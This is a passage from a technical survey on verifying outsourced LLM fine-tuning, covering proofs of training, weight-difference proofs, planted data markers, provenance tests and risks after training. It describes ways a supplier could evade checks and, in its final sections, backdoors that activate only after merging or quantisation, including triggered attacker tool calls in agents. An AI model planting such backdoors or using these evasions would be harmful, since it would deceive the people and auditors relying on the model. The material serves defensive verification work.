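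These rates depend on how many steps the cheat alters, which Akgül and colleagues do not state. If the auditor checks 10% of steps, picking them independently, the chance of catching the cheat reaches 99% only when at least 44 steps are faulty. A partial proof for our order would save time, but it would give up the main advantage over sampled reruns.

### Comparing the proving time with other systems

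Proofs of training are a recent development. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training "substantially harder" to prove than a model's answers, because it takes a long time, each step builds on the state left by the last, and it often involves randomness. Garg and colleagues tested such proofs in 2023 on logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zkDL extended them the same year to image networks with tens of millions of weights.

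Kaizen followed in 2024. It combines the proofs of many steps into one that stays small and quick to check. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that speed, proving 3,125 steps would take about 32 days.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned to language models in *zkLoRA*. Their system, later renamed VeriLoRA, proves LoRA fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. On one NVIDIA A100, a step took 122 seconds to prove for the smallest model and 249 for the slowest of the 13-billion-weight models. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds.

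But each of these steps used a batch of one example. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, proving all 200,000 in our order would take 282 days on one A100 for the 3-billion-weight model, even without the commitments. The supplier could divide this among many GPUs but would still have to pay for them. The system also trains adapters only on the value projections in each layer's attention mechanism. Its proof of the weight update covers only matrix additions and multiplications, not the square roots and divisions in AdamW.

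The 16.8 seconds for a batch of 64 comes to about one second of GPU time per example, less than a hundredth of what Liao and colleagues needed for their smallest model. Akgül and colleagues do not name their base model or give its size, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from a better method and how much from a smaller model.

The paper's formula for the amount of computation counts the trainable weights and the attention checks but leaves out multiplications by the frozen weights. The program needs those multiplications to compute the gradients, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 256 times as many frozen weights as there are trainable weights in a rank-8 update. A customer ordering an update to a 7-billion-weight model should therefore not rely on the 14.6-hour figure until someone has reproduced the speed on a named model of that size.

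Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model, so the supplier instead proves the finished model's loss on a set of texts, without revealing the weights. The auditor chooses the texts only after the supplier has committed to those weights. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds, regardless of how long the training had lasted. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data.

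Such a proof can show that the update improved the model, but not how the supplier did it. A supplier that ran only 1,500 of the 3,125 steps, or used forbidden data, would pass if the loss was low enough.

### Quotas and hashes in the published design

The quotas Akgül and colleagues describe need clarifying before a customer could rely on the system. For each pass over the data, they allow 12,000 general examples, 1,800 on safety, 600 medical, 900 financial and 300 containing artificial sensor data, a total of 15,600. The paper's main dataset has 200,000 examples. If every example fell into one of these categories, an honest pass would use almost 13 times the total allowed.

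The quotas may apply only to a separate test collection that Akgül and colleagues assembled to try out such rules. If so, the runs without violations show that the counting works, but the quotas covered at most a small part of the training data. The customer in our example would have to make sure that the medical quota covers all 200,000 examples.

The second detail affects whether a user can match the proof to a file. Akgül and colleagues define h(t), the value that identifies the model at step t, in two ways. In one place it is a hash of the weights:

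h(t) = H(θ(t))

In another it is a link in a chain:

h(t+1) = H(h(t) ‖ H(Δ(t)) ‖ η(t) ‖ meta(t))

where Δ(t) is the update and meta(t) contains the step number and similar information.

With the first definition, a customer can hash the delivered weights and compare the result with the final value in the proof. With the second, the customer would need the updates from all 3,125 steps to make this check. The proof is meant to keep those updates secret, so a dishonest supplier could attach a valid proof to a different adapter. The two definitions serve different purposes, so the simplest solution is to use both under different names and publish the final hash of the weights.

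### A tolerance that may be larger than a training step

The most serious question is how much error the proof accepts. To save time, Akgül and colleagues approximate the softmax, the operation that turns a model's scores into probabilities. They allow an error of 0.003 by default, plus a smaller amount for rounding, and accept a result if it is within this total of the correct value "for each coordinate". They apply this rule to the equation for updating the weights, so it most naturally means that each weight may be off by about 0.003 after each step.

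A tolerance of 0.003 would be far too large. Akgül and colleagues do not state their peak learning rate, but Xia and colleagues used 0.0002 for LoRA, as our manifest does. AdamW rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so the change from a correctly performed step would be about a fifteenth of the tolerance. In the earlier example, the weight should have moved from 0.0100 to 0.0099. The proof would pass with any value from 0.0069 to 0.0129, including 0.0100, the value the weight would have if the supplier had skipped the step.

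As with a tolerance for reruns, the errors can add up. Over 3,125 steps, a supplier could move each weight by as much as 3,125 × 0.003 ≈ 9.4 in a direction of its choice. Trained LoRA weights are usually much smaller than that, so a run on permitted examples could drift towards an adapter trained on forbidden data. The proof would still be valid, but it would provide almost no evidence of where the final weights came from.

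The rejected tests do not show whether the tolerance for the weights is strict enough. If the program accurately reports a sudden rise in the learning rate, that rise fails the comparison with the manifest at any tolerance. A better test would keep the declared settings and change the weights by slightly less than 0.003.

The tolerance may instead apply only to the softmax values. The supplier could then still influence the gradients, but AdamW would limit how far each weight moves in a step. Either way, the manifest should list the values the tolerance applies to. For the weights, the safest choice is no tolerance, which is possible if the proof covers the exact arithmetic that produced them.

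### Integer arithmetic and the delivered weights

GPUs train with floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values but cause the rounding differences that complicate reruns. The proof systems described so far use integers modulo a large prime, so their arithmetic is exact. The random check of a matrix product needs this exactness because, with floating-point numbers, A · (B · r) and C · r round differently, and the comparison would fail even for an honest supplier.

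The proof systems therefore convert every number to fixed-point form by multiplying it by a constant S and rounding to the nearest integer. With 14 binary digits after the point, S is 2¹⁴, or 16,384. The number 0.3 becomes 4,915 and 0.25 becomes 4,096. To multiply them, the program computes 4,915 × 4,096 / 16,384 and rounds to 1,229, which represents 0.07501 instead of 0.075.

This error is harmless by itself, but training also involves tiny numbers. With 14 digits, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so an update smaller than 0.00003 rounds to zero. A learning rate that starts at 0.0002 and follows the cosine schedule in our manifest is below 0.00003 for about the last quarter of the run. Most updates would then have no effect unless the program stored the weights with more digits.

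Akgül and colleagues used 14 digits by default but write that larger models may need 20 to keep AdamW stable. In their tests, using 20 digits increased proving time by about 12%. Very large values can also exceed the permitted range. Xia and colleagues had overflow and range problems when they ran language models in fixed-point form, and chose to rerun the floating-point computation instead.

The conversion also creates a second set of weights. Akgül and colleagues' software trains the model in PyTorch, a standard AI training program, and computes fixed-point "shadow" values in parallel for the proof. After thousands of steps, the two versions will usually differ. If the supplier delivers the PyTorch weights, the customer receives an adapter that no proof covers. The check could accept differences within a set tolerance, but that would give a dishonest supplier the same freedom as before.

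The supplier should therefore deliver the weights that the proved arithmetic produced. In our order, it could divide the final integers by 16,384 and store the results as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which represent them exactly. The customer could then multiply by 16,384 to recover the integers and check their hash. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has too few digits and would change many of the weights, so the manifest has to specify the file's number format as well as the arithmetic.

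### Proving the GPU's own calculation

None of these systems comes close to proving the full training of the largest models. Shavit wrote in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite both judgements in their June 2026 proposal and argue that they apply to existing methods, not to zero-knowledge proofs in general. Their design proves the floating-point calculation itself, but only for a random sample of values.

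The developer first commits to the data, the starting weights and a full description of the training procedure. During training, it hashes six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step and publishes the hashes. The auditor later picks a step and some random entries in one of that step's matrix products. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs and supplies the inputs and output for each entry, with Merkle paths to the published hashes.

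A proof program then recalculates each chosen entry. It splits every floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, all integers, and uses constraints to enforce the rounding rules. One multiplication and addition needs about 90 constraints. The result must match the GPU's bit for bit, so the program must reproduce the exact order of additions and rounding rules of each type of GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a general method for describing these as an open problem, though Badash and colleagues have worked out the rules for three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

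Hashes alone can't show that the published values came from the real training run, because a developer could invent a consistent set. The auditor therefore also installs taps on the cables between the developer's machines to record a hash of the data that passes through. If the developer later claims that one machine sent certain gradients to another, the auditor can check the claim against the tap's record. A network card with signed software could do this more cheaply, but the auditor would have to trust its maker.

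The taps record only traffic between machines. A LoRA run like the one in our example can fit on a single server, where the GPUs exchange data over internal connections or not at all, so the taps would have nothing to record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed the system for the first, general training of very large models, and leave reinforcement learning and models that activate only some of their parts to later work.

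### What they measured and what they estimated

The best-known figure in the proposal is a total overhead of 2 to 10% of the training cost. It combines measurements on a small model with estimates for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Repeatable training takes 1.6% longer at 2,048 tokens, 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192 | Measured on a Llama model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 GPUs |
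| Repeatable settings lose 64–89% of the bandwidth when GPUs split individual layers | Measured in communication tests |
| Hashing intermediate values adds 0.5–1.5% | Estimated from a slower test program |
| Proving one step takes about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimated for 405 billion weights |
| All the auditor's challenges cost about 0.33% of the training budget | Estimated |
| A working proof of concept takes about 36 months | Estimated |

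Even the measured part may not apply to other suppliers. At 2,048 tokens, Xia and colleagues found that repeatable kernels slowed LoRA training of a 7-billion-weight model by 49.5%, compared with 1.6% for Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The two studies used different GPUs, software and training methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also chose a setting for each operation instead of using PyTorch's general switch for repeatable results, which may explain some of the gap. A supplier would have to measure the overhead on its own system.

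The estimates for proving assume that each GPU can process a million constraints per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call possibly optimistic. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. The team regards this as the greatest risk in its plan and has set a first target of only a million weights. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, the team would have to redesign the system.

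The proposal also doesn't contradict the earlier judgements about proving everything. By its own figures, proving every multiplication in one step of the 405-billion-weight model would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, or roughly 174 years on 1,024 GPUs at the assumed speed. The overhead looks small because the auditor checks only 4,605 random entries in a typical matrix product.

This sample is more than large enough to catch an error that affects 1% of the entries, but if someone alters only ten entries out of 33 million, the chance of finding one is about 0.1%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,610 challenges for a run of 100,000 steps, so the auditor would check no more than 11% of the steps, and usually just one operation in each. The method is suited to detecting large violations, such as training for longer than an international agreement allows, but offers much less protection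 against an intruder who changes a few steps to plant a backdoor.

Newer theoretical work may make it possible to check whole matrix products again. Bitan and colleagues have adapted the sum-check protocol to calculations with small errors. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) builds a layer-by-layer proof for approximate calculations and works out how precise the prover's arithmetic must be. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that such a method for GPU arithmetic could make the largest part of their proving work 10 to 100 times smaller. However, the method would reintroduce a tolerance for error, and its designers would have to show that a supplier can't hide useful changes within that tolerance.

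## Checks on the released weights when the training record is missing or secret

Reruns and proofs of training need records that the supplier made during the run. Many models come without them, and nobody can create them afterwards. The verifier can still compare the finished model with the base model it supposedly came from. The comparison shows how the weights changed, but not what the supplier did to change them.

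### Subtracting the base model from the update

If both sets of weights are open, the verifier subtracts one from the other, matrix by matrix:

Δ = W* − W₀

where W₀ is a matrix in the base model and W* is the same matrix in the update. Suppose a layer has only nine weights:

```
W₀ =   0.50  −0.20   0.10        W* =   0.51  −0.20   0.12
       0.30   0.40  −0.60               0.32   0.40  −0.56
      −0.10   0.20   0.70              −0.11   0.20   0.68

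Δ  =   0.01   0.00   0.02
       0.02   0.00   0.04
      −0.01   0.00  −0.02
```

Six of the nine weights changed. The overall size of the change, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), is √0.003 ≈ 0.055. Every row of Δ is a multiple of (1, 0, 2), so the change has rank 1, as a rank-1 LoRA adapter would produce. If the supplier had also raised the middle weight by 0.03, the second row would no longer be a multiple of (1, 0, 2), and the rank would be 2.

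For large matrices, a program computes the singular values of Δ, which give the size of the change in each independent direction. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Rounding raises this count if the supplier adds the adapter to the base model and delivers the result in BF16. In that format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding leaves tiny differences throughout the matrix. After a rank-8 update, the verifier would see eight large singular values and thousands of very small ones.

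The manifest in our example allows rank-8 changes in the attention layers and none elsewhere. The verifier might find any of the following:

| Difference from the base model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rank 8 in the attention layers, nothing elsewhere | The update fits the manifest |
| Rank 16 in the attention layers | The supplier added two adapters, perhaps one for each training stage |
| Full rank in every layer | The supplier retrained all the weights |
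| As large as the weights themselves | The supplier used a different base model, or reordered its parts |
| None | The supplier returned the base model |

A rank of 16 is not necessarily a violation, because the order includes both fine-tuning and safety training. The manifest should therefore state whether safety training continues with the same adapter or starts a new one.

The comparison reveals nothing about the training data or the number of training steps. A supplier can produce a rank-8 change with 1,500 steps or 3,125, and with permitted or forbidden examples. It could also retrain all the weights and keep only the eight largest directions of the change. A small change can also introduce harmful behaviour, as *PoTS* (2025) notes for backdoors.

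### Proving limits on a secret change

If the supplier keeps the weights secret, the verifier can't subtract them. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose that the supplier commit to both sets of weights and give a zero-knowledge proof that the difference stays within agreed limits. They define three kinds of limit for a matrix:

- **Norm:** ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε. This is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector.
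- **Rank:** rank(Δ) ≤ r.
- **Number of entries:** ‖Δ‖₀ ≤ k, where ‖Δ‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero.

A policy can set different limits for different layers. For our order, it would allow rank 8 in the attention layers and k = 0 everywhere else. The verifier also has to confirm that the commitment to the base model matches the published model, because the proof does not check this.

To prove the rank, the supplier's program turns the matrix into a polynomial with the entries as coefficients. Multiplying the small Δ above by 100 to get whole numbers gives

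P(X, Y) = 1 + 2Y² + 2X + 4XY² − X² − 2X²Y²

= (1 + 2X − X²) · (1 + 2Y²)

A matrix of rank 1 splits into one product like this, and a matrix of rank r splits into a sum of r products. The supplier commits to the factors, and the verifier then picks a random point, say X = 3 and Y = 2. Both sides equal −18, so the check passes. If the supplier had secretly raised the middle weight by 0.03, P would contain an extra 3XY and equal 0 at this point, while the product would still equal −18. Real proofs use numbers modulo a 77-digit prime, so a false equation has almost no chance of holding at a random point.

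Because the equation must hold exactly, an honest supplier can fail the check if it rounds the weights after adding the adapter, since rounding gives the weight change a much higher rank. The supplier therefore has to commit to weights with enough digits to hold the product of the two LoRA matrices exactly.

To prove that at most k weights changed, the supplier commits to a list of the changes. The verifier then assigns a random number to every weight. The supplier multiplies each change by its weight's number, adds up the results, and proves that the total is the same for the listed changes as for the real difference between the models. If the supplier left a change off the list, the totals would match for only one possible value of that weight's random number.

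Shang and Chen report a 3.8-megabyte proof for a transformer with 7 billion weights. It took 8.2 minutes to produce on one NVIDIA A100 and 310 milliseconds to check. Proving every training step, as Akgül and colleagues do, would take hours for our order. Licences prevented Shang and Chen from sharing the real models, so they published their code with artificial weights of the same dimensions. Outsiders can use these to repeat the timings, but not the tests on real models.

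### The argument that unstructured changes have no short proof

Shang and Chen argue that these proofs can be short only because each limit gives the change a simple structure. Their theorem covers a policy that lets the supplier change any share α of a model's n weights, with α below a quarter. Under that policy, a one-message proof of compliance that is secure against a supplier with unlimited computing power must grow in proportion to n. The result doesn't apply to most practical proof systems, because they assume only that the supplier can't break certain cryptography.

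The argument uses a communication problem. Two people each hold a string of n bits and know that the strings differ either in at most t places or in at least 3t. One sends the other a single message, and the recipient must use it to work out which case holds. Shang and Chen write that the message must be about as long as the strings. A short proof would serve as a short message, so they conclude that no short proof exists.

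However, this puzzle is easy when t is a fixed share of n. To tell whether two strings differ in 10% or 30% of places, one person can send the bits at a few hundred random positions, and the other can estimate the share from those. The verifier in the theorem can also see both sets of weights, so it could count the changed entries without any proof. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and it remains open whether unstructured changes have short proofs. The practical case for using structure is stronger, since Shang and Chen estimate that a general-purpose proof for the same 7-billion-weight model would exceed a gigabyte.

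### Why the norm test accepts changes that are too large

The norm proof has a more serious problem. The program gives every entry of Δ a random plus or minus sign and adds them up. It does this m times with different signs, and the supplier proves that each total lies between −τ and τ, where

τ = ε √(2 log(2m/δ))

and δ is the accepted chance of error. In the tests ε was 0.05, for which Shang and Chen's formula suggests roughly 8,000 totals. With δ = 2⁻³⁰, τ is then about 7.8ε.

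If the supplier changes a single weight by 7ε, every total is either 7ε or −7ε, so all 8,000 pass. Computing more totals doesn't help, because they all have the same size. A supplier can therefore exceed the limit almost eightfold, although Shang and Chen report that the test rejects any change more than 10% over it. They also recommend setting ε at two to three times the norm of an ordinary update. The supplier could then change a single weight by 16 to 23 times that norm and still pass the test.

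Changes spread over many weights are easier to catch, but the 10% figure is wrong for them too. Their totals roughly follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is the Frobenius norm of the change. If that norm is 1.1ε, a total beyond 7.8ε is more than seven standard deviations from the mean, which will almost never happen in 8,000 tries. The test would catch such a change about half the time if the norm were 2ε, and almost always if it were 2.6ε.

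The soundness theorem states that any accepted change has a norm of at most (1 + γ)ε, for some constant γ. Proving this requires showing that an oversized change often produces a large total, but the lemma Shang and Chen cite shows only that a small change rarely does. The single-weight change is a counterexample, because none of its totals exceeds τ. No constant γ makes the theorem true, because the ratio of τ to ε grows as m rises or δ falls.

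The choice of norm causes the opposite error, in which the test rejects permitted updates. The policy limits the spectral norm, but the lemma applies to the Frobenius norm. Shang and Chen extend the lemma to the spectral norm because it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. They would need the reverse inequality, since a matrix with a small spectral norm can have a large Frobenius norm.

For example, a supplier could add ε to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This change multiplies every vector by ε, so its spectral norm is ε and the policy allows it. Its Frobenius norm is √4,096 · ε = 64ε. About nine in ten of the totals would exceed 7.8ε, and the test would reject the update.

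The guarantee therefore needs the Frobenius norm, which Shang and Chen use in their examples and their advice on choosing limits. An honest update whose Frobenius norm is at most ε passes with probability at least 1 − δ. The supplier could also prove a limit on the average of the squared totals, which would let the verifier catch dishonest updates. On average, a squared total equals the square of the Frobenius norm. For the single weight that moved by 7ε, every squared total is 49ε², so the violation would be obvious. With 8,000 totals, the verifier could measure the norm to within about 1%, precisely enough to detect an excess of 10%.

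The verifier must also draw the signs after the supplier has committed to the new weights. A supplier that knew the signs in advance could take almost any large change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and adjust it by about 2% to make all 8,000 totals zero. Shang and Chen list the signs among the public parameters but don't state that they must be drawn this late.

### Planting marked examples in the training data

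A customer who provides the training data can also check whether the supplier used it at all. In *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024), the customer copies a few examples and marks the copies. Each marked question ends with the same unusual phrase, the trigger, and each marked answer begins with another, the signature. A language model writes both phrases to suit the subject of the data. The customer mixes the marked examples with the others before handing over the dataset. After receiving the trained model, the customer asks it some of the marked questions and counts how many answers begin with the signature.

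In effect, the customer plants a harmless backdoor in the data. A model that trained on the data should have learned the backdoor, while the base model has almost no chance of producing its signature.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, usually marking about 0.5% of the examples. A model passed if it gave the signature for at least 10% of the marked questions. Depending on the dataset, the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B gave it for 61% to 100% of the marked questions, and those of Llama 2 7B for 36% to 100%. Both models had their lowest rates on summaries of Japanese news articles. Ten questions were enough to detect the signature in every case, and Zhang and colleagues estimated the chance of passing by guesswork at around 10⁻⁴⁰. The marked examples added about 1% to the supplier's work and had little effect on the models' quality.

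The method also works when the customer never receives the weights. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both models produced the signature every time.

But passing shows only that the supplier did some training on the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with 50 marked examples among 10,000 and a pass mark of half the signatures, a supplier would have to use about 35% of the data to have even a 1% chance of passing. This assumes that the model learns each signature separately, but all the marked examples share one trigger and one signature. In a test on recipes, five marked examples were enough for Gemma 2B to respond to all of them.

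Our order would contain 1,000 marked examples. A supplier that ran only 1,500 of the 3,125 steps would still train on about 480 of them and almost certainly pass. The test might be more sensitive if the customer used many pairs of phrases, with about five examples of each because one or two were too few for the model to learn from. Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

A supplier that finds the marked examples can train on those alone. GPT-4o found them only when they made up 10 of 100 examples. Searching for repeated phrases may work better. In the recipe data and a set of reading questions, the most common ten-word phrases identified the marked examples. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack unreliable because the supplier doesn't know how long the phrases are, but a computer can try many lengths quickly.

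The signature test can't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning or confirm the number of training passes. A failed test does not prove cheating, because an honest run may not reliably teach the model the signature.

### Testing descent from the weights

Someone who downloads a finished model from a marketplace could not have marked its training data, and may not know which base model's weights to subtract. A statistical test can show whether the model was derived from a particular candidate base model.

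One such test uses the order of a network's hidden units, the components that make up its layers. Training starts from random weights, so unit 17 in one model has no special connection to unit 17 in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning, however, leaves each unit in its place. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the matched units come in the same order. From this they calculate a p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would match at least this well.

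The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

A supplier can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of values that any shuffle must reorder in the same way. If the models are related, the two matchings agree. This test still found the relationship after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it works across different architectures.

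The second test has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, so Zhu and colleagues checked it on two models they trained on the same data from different random weights. At four points during training, the results ranged from 0.027 to 0.81. The usual threshold of 0.05 would have produced one false alarm. A verifier can set a far stricter threshold, because related pairs gave values close to zero.

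Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it learned only from another model's answers. A supplier could therefore copy much of a model's behaviour by training on its answers, without the test detecting a relationship.

### Testing descent from the answers

If a model is available only as an online service, the verifier has to compare its outputs with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short, unfinished texts to the tested model, the suspected base model and unrelated control models, and count how often the tested model predicts the same next token as each of the others. They conclude that the tested model derives from the suspected base only if it agrees with that base significantly more often than with every control.

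Suppose a model gives the same token as the suspected base for 1,800 of 3,000 prompts. That count means little by itself, because any two good language models agree on many tokens. But if the closest control model matches the base on only 1,300, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real relationships. With only four randomly chosen controls, however, the share of reported relationships that were real fell to 55% on one collection of models and below 10% on a more varied one. Two medical models may agree unusually often just because both are medical, so the controls should include models with the same specialism. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the supplier isn't trying to evade the test, for instance by altering some answers.

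A marketplace that compares each new model with many candidates is more likely to raise a false alarm. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing the candidates together. The program tests whether any candidate is significantly closer to the new model than the group as a whole. If so, it moves the closest one to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest.

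With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 entries on average. In a separate test of whether a model descended from any of the candidates, precision and recall both exceeded 97%. Older methods produced more false alarms as the number of candidates grew. The improvement requires many prompts. Qiu and colleagues used 100,000 per model by default, although 15,000 were enough in some settings.

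The developer of the base model can also use the order in which that model saw its training data as evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this order in exact tests that need no access to the suspected model beyond its outputs. The tests require either obtaining a great many tokens from that model or retraining several others. An outside verifier would also need at least part of the data order, which many developers won't disclose.

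### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

In January 2026, the South Korean company Upstage had to defend its claim that it had trained Solar Open 100B from scratch. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, another AI company, had compared the model with GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, he found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' parameters for LayerNorm, an operation that keeps the values inside a network within a stable range, and suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned the Chinese model.

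Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded at a verification meeting in Seoul. According to Digital Today, he called the similarity a statistical illusion and said the parameters in question made up about 0.0004% of the model. He also objected to cosine similarity as a measure.

That objection is sound. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and LayerNorm scales are often positive numbers of similar size. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of over 99%, although their ups and downs do not match. The ordinary correlation coefficient, r, subtracts each list's average first and gives −0.5.

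Ko's own repository, *solar vs glm*, concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone are not enough to decide whether one model derives from another. It reports a correlation (r) of about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT, which derives from GLM, and about 0.02 between GLM and Phi, which is unrelated. It recommends methods that examine more of the model, such as HuRef, which compares the directions of weight vectors, and REEF, which compares the models' internal responses to the same inputs.

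### Why descent is not compliance

For our order, even a perfect test of descent would show only whether the supplier started from the agreed base model. This is useful if the customer suspects a cheaper substitute. But updates trained for 1,500 steps, for 3,125 steps or on 16,000 medical examples can all descend from that base, so the test wouldn't distinguish them. The tests of Zhu and colleagues also give the same kind of result for a parent and its offspring as for two models with a common ancestor, so a positive result doesn't show which model came first.

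A model's descent also doesn't show whether the supplier had permission to use the base model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, after users noticed references to Kimi in Composer 2, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5 and said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Kimi's developer, Moonshot, described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. A test could have revealed the undeclared base model, but confirming that Cursor was allowed to use it would require the contract.

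## Changes made after the last proven step

A rerun or a proof of training ends with a set of weights. In our example these are the adapter's weights after safety training, and the customer can identify them by their hash if the proof contains a hash of the weights themselves. But few users run the adapter in that form. Somebody adds it to the base model, converts the result to a smaller format, packs it with other files, and uploads it or serves it through an API, which lets customers send requests to a hosted model. The training record covers none of these steps, and most of them can change the model's behaviour.

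| Step | Does repeating it give the same result? | What would expose a change |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the adapter into the base model | Yes, with the same software and number format | Hashes of the base model, adapter and merged file |
| Merging with other models | Usually, if the recipe and any random seed are known | Hashes of all the source models, and the recipe |
| Quantisation | Yes, with the same program build, settings and calibration file | Hashes of the input, output and calibration file, and the build settings |
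| File conversion | Usually | Hashes of the input and output, and the program's release |
| Adding a tokenizer, chat template and loading code | Yes, because this only copies files | A hash of every file in the tested package |
| Upload | Yes, the file should stay the same | The file's hash and the hub's version number |
| Re-upload by someone else | Yes, if it is an exact copy | The original hash and the first supplier's signature |
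| Serving through an API | No, because settings and routing can change at any time | A signed hardware record, or tests of the answers |

A verifier can repeat most of these steps and compare hashes. A match shows that someone carried out the step as stated, but not that the new file behaves like the old one. This limitation matters most for merging and quantisation.

### Merging an adapter or several models

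A verifier who has the adapter and the base model can repeat their merge on an ordinary computer.

Users also merge whole models, for instance by averaging the weights of a medical model and a coding model that share a base. The result is a new model, and tests of the two originals don't show how it will behave. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant components in the source models to undermine the merged model's safety training.

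*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant in the one model the attacker manipulates. After the user merges that model with harmless ones, the merged model gives harmful answers when the trigger appears. The attacker doesn't know which other models the user will merge with it.

Repeating the merge would produce the right hash in both cases, because the person who merged the models did nothing wrong, so somebody has to test the merged model itself. In our order, the customer can avoid the problem by forbidding merges with other models. Subtracting the base model would usually expose a violation, since another model's changes are unlikely to fit within a rank-8 update of the attention layers.

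### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If the permitted values are 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, weights of 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1. Two models can therefore differ at full precision but be identical after quantisation. An attacker can exploit this to make a model look harmless until someone quantises it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, first showed that a large language model can be manipulated to appear safe at full precision but become unsafe when converted to a lower-precision format. They manipulated StarCoder-3b, a programming model, so that 82.6% of its code in a security test was free of vulnerabilities at full precision, but only 2.8% was after conversion to an 8-bit format. The original model had scored 70.5% at full precision, so a user comparing the two there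 would have preferred the manipulated one.

That attack worked on simple formats that users can apply when they load a model. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended it to nine widely used GGUF formats, which use more careful rounding. Across three models, the difference between the full-precision and converted versions reached 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting the attacker's content into answers, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. The following year, *Widening the Gap* introduced an attack that also worked consistently on more sophisticated methods, where earlier attacks had failed.

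The consequences can be worse for AI agents, which can run commands or send data through software tools, because no person has to act on the answer. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) tested six models of up to 9 billion weights on inputs containing a trigger. At full precision, the models never made the attacker's tool call. After quantisation in whichever of three formats worked best for the attacker, they made it in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task.

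Liu and Yan also served one of these models through two connections that loaded the same file. One ran the model at 16-bit precision, and it behaved normally. The other rounded the weights to 4 bits while loading them, and the model made the attacker's call in every test. The file's hash was correct both times, so a record of what the customer tested has to include the precision at which the model ran.

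### An adapter that changes its behaviour on a quantised base

Our order is exposed to a variant of this attack because the supplier delivers an adapter and the customer may quantise the base model to save memory. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that manipulates only the adapter. One manipulated adapter, meant for content moderation, correctly labelled requests about a restricted subject as unsafe when used with the full-precision base model, but labelled them safe when the base was quantised. The attack worked with five quantisation methods and carried over to settings the attacker had not prepared for.

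The order of merging and quantising matters even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a base weight is 0.14, the adapter adds 0.02, and the permitted values are again multiples of 0.1. If the customer merges the adapter first, the weight becomes 0.16, which rounds to 0.2. If the customer quantises the base first and keeps the adapter separate, the result is 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12. The two orders produce different models, so the manifest should specify the order and the format.

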